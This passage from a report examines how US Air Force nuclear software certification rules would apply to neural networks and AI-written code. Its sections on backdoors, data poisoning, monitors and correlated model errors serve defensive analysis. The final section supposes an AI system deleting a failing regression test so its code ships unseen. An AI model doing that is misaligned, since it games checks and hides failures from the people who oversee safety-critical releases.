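| Detection of software faults (8.10.5) | Needs a separate check | Same |
| Authorized functions and nothing else (4.6.4) | Possible with a proof that covers every input | Any proof lapses at the next update |

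Engineers often train networks with Python tools, and Python is not an accepted language. But a trained network is mostly multiplications and additions, so they could export this one as a few dozen lines of C and a table of numbers.

Determinism takes more care because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors may combine the parts of a long sum in an order that varies from run to run, and a score very close to zero could then change sign. A single processor core that always adds in the same order avoids this problem. If engineers later moved the network to a different processor, the network would need a new NSCCA focused on the effects of the move.

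A frozen network is still nondeterministic if its program draws random numbers, as many language models do when choosing words. Paragraph 8.16.2 bars software that issues safing commands or cancels critical signals from using any algorithm with random execution.

Memory faults are a smaller concern because the manual already requires memory hardware that corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. Without that correction, one flipped bit could change a model weight of 0.8 into a number with 39 digits in a common number format.

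### What an auditor could learn from the parameters

Paragraph 8.2.1.1 requires the developer to trace each surety requirement to the lowest unit of software, "typically the function or procedure". In the C version of the network, a single function computes the score. A developer could trace the requirement "withhold the signal outside the target area" to that function and stop there.

An examiner could object that the same function would work in a hoist monitor with five sensors, and that only its parameters make it a navigation check. The manual classifies parameters as software, so the requirements trace should arguably include them, but no single parameter corresponds to a requirement.

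Conventional guidance programs also contain tables of numbers, such as a missile's drag at different speeds, but an engineer can compare each entry in a drag table with a wind tunnel measurement. A weight in the network's third layer does not represent any physical quantity, so the engineer has no measurement to compare it with.

The audit rule raises the same difficulty. An auditor could read the C code in an hour and still learn almost nothing from the 13,101 parameters. The audit rule is only advice, but the Department of the Air Force's hardware manual, 91-118, requires designers to make it possible to verify all applicable criteria. A developer who cannot explain the parameters would therefore need another way to verify what they do.

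Coverage testing, the Air Force's preferred method for finding unused code, would not help much. It checks whether the tests run every statement in a program. If a saboteur hid an instruction that ran only after a rare message, ordinary tests would probably never run it, so it would show up in the coverage report as untested. But the network's C code runs every multiplication for every input, so a few tests would give nearly complete coverage even if the parameters contained a hidden response.

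A closer equivalent would be to record which neurons give zero and which give a positive result, since the network applies a different formula for each combination. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most of them probably cannot occur, but no team could test even a tiny fraction of the rest.

Paragraph 8.10.5 requires software to detect and respond to faults that affect critical signals. A conventional program can detect a failed memory check or a missing message, but a wrong score from the network looks like any other score. The surrounding code could reject impossible readings, such as a negative speed, and withhold the signal if any reading fell outside the range of the training data. It could still miss a combination of five ordinary readings that never occurred together in training.

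### Why continued learning fails

Paragraph 8.4 requires developers to design software without "the ability to modify its own instructions". This appears to ban learning in service, but a developer could argue that learning changes a network's parameters, not its instructions. That argument has some support, because the manual counts parameters as software but does not call them instructions.

The rule on certified configurations is much harder to avoid. Under paragraph 8.3.3, the program office may field only certified software, and the verification team should show that the operational version is identical to the certified one, perhaps by comparing every bit. A network that kept learning once fielded would fail this comparison after its first update, and if 400 missiles learned separately, their configurations could soon all differ.

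Other rules would also make it hard to certify a network that changes its parameters in flight. The developer must put constants in read-only memory, and the system must verify its programs and initialization files each time it starts. If the network saved its new parameters, they would not match the approved copy at the next start. The developer must also put every change to controlled software through the same complete testing process as the original code, which is impossible if the change happens in flight.

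A program office could still use new data if each missile or aircraft recorded its readings without learning from them. Engineers could later train a new version on the ground, freeze it and submit it for certification. This would satisfy the rules on configuration, but each new version would need another Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

### How many tests the limits would require

The hardware manual limits the chance of a false navigation validation signal to 1 in 1,000 per missile. Suppose testers simulate *n* flights that should not produce a signal, and the network correctly withholds it every time. If its true failure probability were *p*, the chance of *n* correct results in a row would be

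(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a network exactly at the limit would pass all of them no more than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

| Limit | Event | Failure-free trials | Time at 1,000 trials per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | False navigation validation signal | About 3,000 | 3 seconds |
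| 1 in 1 million | Inadvertent prearm signal | About 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 trillion | Inadvertent programmed launch | About 3 trillion | 95 years |

Going by the last figure, a thousand computers could finish the work in about five weeks, but each trial would have to represent a missile's entire service life, because the launch limit applies to each missile over the system's whole lifetime. If that life is 30 years, 3 trillion trials represent 90 trillion missile-years. A real force of 400 missiles would need 225 billion years to accumulate them. A simulator could skip the uneventful periods, but its designers would first have to know which events could cause a launch.

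The navigation network has a much easier target, because 3,000 simulated flights are well within reach. Whether the result means anything depends on four assumptions:

- The simulated flights occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose the network always fails in a kind of jamming that testers expect in 1 flight in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials include no such flight. If an enemy used that jamming against 1 missile in 20, the failure rate would be 50 times the limit.
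- The trials are independent. If engineers make 3,000 flights by slightly varying 100 recorded ones, the results may be worth little more than 100 trials.
- The testers can recognize every failure. For navigation, a slow and accurate simulation can calculate where the missile would land. For an intrusion detector, people would have to label the images.
- The network does not change. If it fails once and engineers retrain it, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials involved different parameters.

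The Air Force applies the limit to faults throughout the system, so the network's faults can account for only part of it. If designers allotted half the limit to the network and half to sensors and wiring, testers would need about 6,000 failure-free trials.

### Behavior that tests do not reveal

Statistical tests can miss sabotage, just as ordinary tests can. Suppose someone trains the navigation network to issue the signal wrongly whenever each of its five readings falls within a particular 1% of its range. Those conditions cover one 10-billionth of the possible combinations of readings. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly over all the combinations, they would have about a 1-in-3.3-million chance of finding the sabotage. Researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor, and the condition that activates it a trigger.

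A backdoored network behaves differently in tests than in use, without needing any way to detect a test. Even without sabotage, a network may pass every test and then fail in flight if the simulator's readings are smoother than those from real sensors. The Air Force's requirement for operational data and production-equivalent hardware reduces this risk. A network with five inputs receives few clues that could distinguish a test from a real flight, but a system that processes images or long texts receives many more.

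An NSCCA team can examine the parameters as well as the answers, but this may not be enough to find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives mathematical constructions for two kinds. One uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A model with this backdoor responds normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so testers who can only submit inputs and observe answers cannot detect it.

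The other construction works even against testers who have the architecture, the weights and the training data. It also works when the attacker must use a prescribed training method and data, and can control only the random numbers used in training. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The stronger result applies only to specific methods that learn from randomly generated features, so it does not show that anyone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the navigation network. The signature construction also needs an input large enough to hold a signature. Five 32-bit readings contain only 160 bits, fewer than many common signatures, whereas a camera image has ample room. This kind of backdoor is probably much harder to hide in a small network with few inputs, although the paper does not make this comparison.

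The random-number attack exposes a weakness in the NSCCA team's bit-for-bit comparison. If the team rebuilt only the C program, it would copy any backdoor in the parameters. If it repeated the training with its own random numbers, it would get different parameters and the comparison would fail. If it used the developer's random numbers, it could reproduce the backdoor exactly.

An independent body could draw the random numbers after the developer had fixed the data and training program. Both organizations could then train the network separately and compare the results. This would prevent the developer from choosing the numbers, but it would not reveal false examples in the data.

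*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reassurance about poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor through mislabeled training examples. An attacker might want the backdoor to follow a trigger rule that no defender could work out, even with full access to the model. Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot teach a model such a rule through the labels alone. The attacker's training method has to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same method and learn it too.

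Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a fixed hostile phrase as the hidden response. In one experiment, he compared two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. None of his tests produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

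For a weapon program, the difficulty is obtaining the labeled examples. Kaneko notes that in practice they come from people who deliberately attack the model or from analysis after an incident. An NSCCA team would have no earlier incident to study. When Kaneko used an existing search method to find and label triggers, reconstruction took more examples, and the increase was larger for more complex rules.

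His proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers. A dishonest engineer working for the developer could do either, so the proof is more useful against an outsider who corrupts a data supplier than against an insider, whom an NSCCA also has to cover.

### Proving how a small network behaves

Formal verification offers a way around these problems, because it uses mathematics to cover every input in a range instead of sampling some of them. The hoist monitor shows the idea. It warns when *s* = 0.8*v* + 0.05*t* − 6 is above zero. If vibration stays between 0 and 4 and temperature between 0 and 40, the largest possible score is

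0.8 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 − 6 = −0.8.

The monitor can never warn within those ranges, and nobody has to test a single reading to know it.

A verification tool can calculate bounds for a neural network in the same way, one neuron at a time, but the bounds tend to become loose. Suppose two neurons always give the same value, between 0 and 1, and the score is the difference between them. The score is always zero, but a tool that tracks each neuron separately can show only that it lies between −1 and 1.

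The tool can tighten this result by dividing the inputs into smaller ranges. If each neuron varies by only 0.1 within a range, the score must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each of the navigation network's five inputs into ten parts produces 100,000 cases, which a computer can handle easily. Doing the same for an image with 100 pixels would produce 10¹⁰⁰ cases. The best tools use tighter bounds and divide only where they need to, but large inputs remain difficult.

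An early test involved ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that recommend turns to keep aircraft apart. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so it is almost the same size as the navigation network. Researchers wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

Researchers have held an annual competition in verifying neural networks since 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and the properties to be verified became larger and more complex each year from 2020 to 2022. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research helped fund this work on methods the military might one day need.

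*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the competition's latest round, which set 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. For each problem, a tool had to prove that a property held or find an input that violated it. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of about two minutes, though some had originally taken days. The tool α,β-CROWN won overall.

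Another set of problems, which includes control systems with two to six inputs, is closer to what a weapon examiner would need. The tools must show that a safety property holds throughout a defined region of possible states, whereas many image problems test only whether small changes to one picture would alter the answer. The control networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Verifying even these narrow image problems can take too long. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers specially trained to be easier to verify. The winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994 (about 5%). It ran out of time on 14% of the problems for the hardest network. That network classified 85% of ordinary images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% of images that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same under tiny changes.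 An image matcher or intrusion detector would therefore be much harder to certify than the five-input navigation network.

For the navigation network, a useful property might be that the score is below zero whenever the sideways error exceeds 2 kilometers. A proof that this holds for every possible reading would rule out any backdoor that violated the property, because a trigger is a set of readings. The examiner would not need to find the trigger or understand the weights. This is the strongest argument for certifying a small network, and such a proof could satisfy much of the requirement that software perform authorized functions "and nothing else".

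The proof would cover only the behavior that the property describes. A network could meet the 2-kilometer rule and still issue a false signal when the missile was on course but would land short. The team would need a set of properties that included every situation in which the missile must withhold the signal.

If engineers can write such a complete set of properties, they could perhaps use it as the navigation program and discard the network. The developer's best answer is that the properties might define a broad safety boundary in simple terms, while the network makes finer distinctions inside it. An error inside the boundary would then matter less, but it would still count toward the 1-in-1,000 limit.

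A proof can also fail because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the missile's computer rounds its numbers. The competition's organizers tightened their rules for checking claimed violations in 2026, but they acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on how the computer performs the calculation. A weapon examiner could require a safety margin, such as a proof that the score stays below −0.01 rather than below zero. The team would also have to show that rounding errors could not exceed that margin.

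The tools contain faults. One entrant in 2026 produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug, and the developer of another acknowledged that some of the tool's claims of safety were not proofs. To catch such errors, the competition included problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden violations. The tool that finished second had been developed in only two months with an AI coding assistant. The Air Force advises developers to use mature tools from reputable sources, so an examiner would probably want at least two well-established tools to agree.

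### Adding a simple monitor

The small "keep alive" device that the Department of the Air Force suggests in its software manual would detect a frozen navigation computer but not a false signal, because a computer running a faulty network can keep sending the expected messages. The device would therefore do little to reduce what the program office had to prove about the network.

A more useful monitor would be a short conventional program that checks the network's answer. It could estimate the landing point with a simple formula and block the signal if the estimate fell outside the target area. Engineers could trace, read and test this program in the usual way. The monitor would need an NSCCA because it would validate a critical signal, and the network would probably still need one.

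Two independent checks would reduce the amount of testing needed. If the network and the monitor fail independently, each once in 100 flights, both fail together once in 10,000. Showing that each meets its 1-in-100 limit takes about 300 failure-free trials, compared with about 30,000 to show the 1-in-10,000 rate by testing the combination directly. But if both rely on the same inertial sensor, and its errors make both fail together once in 500 flights, the combined failure rate is at least twice the 1-in-1,000 limit.

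If the monitor alone meets the limit, the program office can make a stronger case, because safety does not depend on the network. The network might improve accuracy by withholding the signal in borderline cases that the simple formula would accept. Its mistakes could waste a weapon but could not by themselves cause a false signal. The monitor and the network would also need separate memory.

Monitors work less well when the network's job is to detect something. Suppose a network watches the weapon's circuits and sends a safing command when it finds a fault. A monitor could catch a fault the network missed only if it could detect that fault itself. Designers could add simple checks for known faults, but the network would be useful mainly for finding other faults, which no monitor would cover.

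### Asking for a deviation

A program office that could not trace requirements to the network's parameters could ask for a deviation from paragraph 8.2.1.1. Under paragraph 8.3.1, it would need approval before submitting the final software for certification, and ideally before spending years developing the network.

The most persuasive request would cover as little as possible. For the navigation network, the office could accept all the rules on programming language, memory, fixed configuration and independent verification, and replace only the explanation of each parameter with a proof covering every possible reading and a conventional monitor. The Safety Center might reasonably find this more convincing than an audit of a long conventional program, because an auditor can overlook a line of code.

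A request for a network that keeps learning would be much weaker. The office would be asking the center to approve parameters that did not yet exist, and earlier tests and proofs would not cover them. A monitor that met the limits on its own could contain some of the danger, but the office would still have to explain why the weapon needed to learn in service when engineers could retrain the network on the ground.

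The Department of the Air Force assigns the four surety standards to a different waiver tier from the design requirements in its software manual, so a deviation from a design requirement would leave the standards in force. The program office would still have to show that the missile had positive measures against accidental and unauthorized use, whatever the center decided about the network's parameters.

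## Code written or checked by AI

A weapon system can depend on a neural network without containing one. Suppose a language model wrote the ordinary C program that runs on the invented aircraft's weapons computer. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and many can write programs from instructions in English. The model stays with the developer, and only the program goes into the aircraft.

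The program still needs an NSCCA because it interprets the prearm command. This does not settle whether it matters that an AI system wrote the code, translated it from an older language or helped verify it. The manual does not address these cases by name, so the answers below are inferences except where they report a stated rule.

### Auto-generated code

Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 applies all its source code requirements to all source code, "even auto-generated code". That phrase was probably written with conventional code generators in mind, which turn an engineering diagram into a program by fixed rules. But the wording has no exception for AI, so the requirements also cover source code written by AI.

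The weapons computer program must follow an approved coding standard and contain no global variables or unused code. If an AI model wrote the code, the developer would have to remove any unused functions it added. If the code relied on a public library, the developer would have to obtain the library's source code and review all of it.

The manual calls for software that is reproducible when developers compile it, but a language model may write a different program each time it receives the same instructions. Developers can avoid this problem by saving one version of the C code and treating it as the source. If they kept only the English instructions and had the model regenerate the program for every release, the verification team's bit-for-bit comparison would probably fail.

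Compilers do not need certification, but the Air Force Safety Center may disqualify a tool or vendor based on threat data. Developers must acquire compilers in a way that keeps anyone from inserting malicious code. One method is a blind buy, in which the seller does not know that the tool is for a nuclear weapon system.

The acquisition rule covers tools that turn source code into machine code, so on a literal reading it does not cover a model that writes the source code. The same danger exists, though, and it would be hard to keep the supplier from learning what the model was used for, as a blind buy requires. A developer who asked a commercial online model for a function that handles prearm commands would reveal the purpose in the first request. Running a copy of the model on isolated computers would keep later requests secret, but it would not remove anything planted in the model during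 training.

### Translating an old program

Suppose a program office wants an AI system to translate a certified program from assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor, into C. The Department of the Air Force requires developers to keep the original language when they modify software, unless the Safety Center approves a change. The office would need a deviation to choose Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, because the manual accepts only Ada, C and C++ for new software.

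Regression testing would not be enough, because a translation replaces every line of source code. The new program would need an NSCCA if the old one did.

A translated program can look right line by line and still behave differently from the original. On an old 16-bit computer, adding 1 to 32,767 might give −32,768, and the programmers may have relied on this. A C version that stores the number in 32 bits would give 32,768. Running both programs on the same inputs would reveal the difference only if a test reached that number.

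A proof that the two programs always give the same output would cover every input. The manual mentions a similar method for programmable logic devices, where a developer can show that two descriptions of a circuit have the same logic. But a program that matches the original would also have any faults in the original, so the team would still have to check the program against its safety requirements.

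### Whether both teams may use the same model

Suppose the developer and the NSCCA team work for different companies, but the developer writes the program with a language model and the NSCCA team uses the same model to look for flaws. The developer and the team have separate managers and budgets, so only their technical independence is in doubt.

The Department of the Air Force wants both teams to use separately acquired copies of the same compiler, and requires the verification team to develop or acquire its tools independently. A verification team that bought its own copy of the developer's model would seem to satisfy the literal wording of both rules.

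The same compiler is used to expose any difference between the two copies, which that reading does not account for. Two copies of a language model, however, may agree that a program is safe because both miss the same flaw. A verification team that relied on the developer's model for its main judgment would therefore not be technically independent in any useful sense. The team could more easily defend using the model to suggest extra tests, provided it also wrote its own tests and audited the code itself. The Safety Center would have to decide, since it must approve the team's independence.

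The verification team is not allowed to share its methods with the developer, but they could also leak through an online AI service that both use. The vendor might train its next model on customers' requests. If those requests described the team's tests, the developer could end up using a model that had learned to write code that passes them. Running separate copies of the model on isolated computers would prevent this.

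### Programs that fail together

A second opinion is less useful the more often the two sources make the same mistakes. Engineers have studied this through N-version programming, in which several teams each write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote on the results. If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and fail independently, the majority will be wrong on only about 3 inputs in a million.

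In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from one specification fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In a conclusion that Ganssle quotes, Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for that particular problem.

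Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages to request 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

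Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5, so a faulty program would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

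Using different coding products made programs only a little less likely to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same product (65%) and 87 of the 158 pairs from different products (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

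*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks, with 12 models, five languages and 224 programming problems. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did so on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed.

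In the same study, majority votes among five programs delivered 44% of the benefit expected from independent failures overall, but only 24% when the same model had written all five. Using different models is therefore better than using one model repeatedly, though it falls well short of independence. None of the 12 models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

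It is unclear whether better models will make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or basic architecture. But Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models had more distinctive failures. The first study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same test.

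The same problem appears outside programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one may work better. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to an online programming site years earlier. A pair failed only if both programs failed on the same input. For one task, the study compared groups of programs with an average failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, a low average because most programs in each group never failed. Pairing two human-written programs reduced that average by a factor of 212, compared with 119 for two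 AI-written programs and 407 for one of each.

Mixed pairs did best in almost all of their comparisons, but Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can distort results when failure rates are this low. They also studied programs rather than reviewers, so their results suggest but do not prove that people are a better check on AI-written code than another AI system would be.

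A simple formula shows how much shared mistakes could matter in verification. Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction *p* of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The fraction that both miss is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 5.5% get past both. With a correlation of 1, 10% do, because the second checker catches no flaws that the first missed.

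In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. So if a safety case depended on a limit such as one in a trillion, an examiner could not justify a figure that assumes independence by running more experiments.

### Results that people can check

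Shared blind spots matter less when an AI system produces something that people can check without trusting it.

| What the AI system produces | How the team can check it | What the team still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An input that triggers a fault | Run it on production-equivalent hardware | Very little |
| A machine-checked proof | Run a proof checker | The checker and the wording of the property |
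| A report that the program looks safe | Repeat the review | The AI system, unless the team repeats everything |

If a model predicts that three messages will make the weapons computer send a prearm command while a consent switch is open, the team can send those messages to a test computer and see whether the command appears. If it does, the flaw is real, however the model found it. A wrong prediction wastes only a few minutes. The Department of the Air Force already recommends fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, so AI-suggested inputs should fit easily into an NSCCA.

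A proof can show that a program is free of a whole class of faults. Suppose the program represents each of two consent switches as 1 when closed and 0 when open, multiplies the two numbers, and sends the prearm command only if the product is 1. If either number is 0, the product is 0, so the program cannot send the command. In a machine-checked proof, a proof checker confirms that every step of this argument follows a fixed logical rule. The checker can be much smaller than the AI model that wrote the proof, and it should reject any step that breaks the rules.

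The team must still decide whether the property is the right one. The proof covers the two numbers inside the computer, but a jammed switch could report 1 when nobody had consented. A model might also prove an easier statement than the safety requirement, so a person should write the property or at least read it closely.

A proof could help an NSCCA team show that the software does nothing beyond its authorized functions. A model's report that it found no flaws is much weaker evidence and could not show this alone, because the model may have missed a flaw or analyzed the program incorrectly.

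### More code than people can audit

AI systems can write code faster than people can read it. If an auditor needs an hour for every 100 lines, a 20,000-line program takes 200 hours to audit, or five working weeks. If a model rewrote the program every week, one auditor would fall further behind each week.

The program office could hire more auditors or have another AI system do most of the reading, but that system might make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code. The better solution is to keep the critical program small and change it rarely, as the Department of the Air Force already encourages. The same auditor would need only five hours to read a 500-line program, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

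Sabotage makes a shared model more dangerous than these studies suggest, because they measured unplanned mistakes. Someone who tampered with the model could train it to write a particular flaw and overlook it during review, which would make the two failures almost perfectly correlated.

AI-written code is in one respect easier to examine than a neural network inside a weapon, because an auditor can read the C program without understanding the model that wrote it. A hidden instruction can be found in the source code. This advantage disappears if the program is too long or confusing for anyone to read properly.

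### Continuous delivery

Attachment 2 of the software manual lets program offices choose their own development methods. A developer may therefore work on nuclear critical software in short cycles, with automated tests and presumably with AI tools. But the Department of the Air Force does not allow continuous delivery of that software, so each release must wait for the independent team.

If an AI system corrected the weapons computer program and released the new version as soon as it passed every automated test, the release would break the rule even if the correction was perfect.

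The first release of the remaining software must still go through full certification. The independent team must also confirm that the design protects the critical software and that the release process is safe. If the team and the Safety Center agree that the design meets the attachment's conditions, the center should allow regular updates without certifying each one. An AI system could then rewrite the maintenance log every day, as long as the log could not send data to the critical software or decrypt a critical signal.

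These updates still need automatic regression tests. The independent team must review the overall testing process but need not review every later change to it. An AI system with permission to edit the tests could therefore delete a test that its new code had failed, and the independent team might never see the change. The manual does not specifically forbid this arrangement. The Safety Center could refuse to approve the release process unless that process required a person to authorize any change to the tests.
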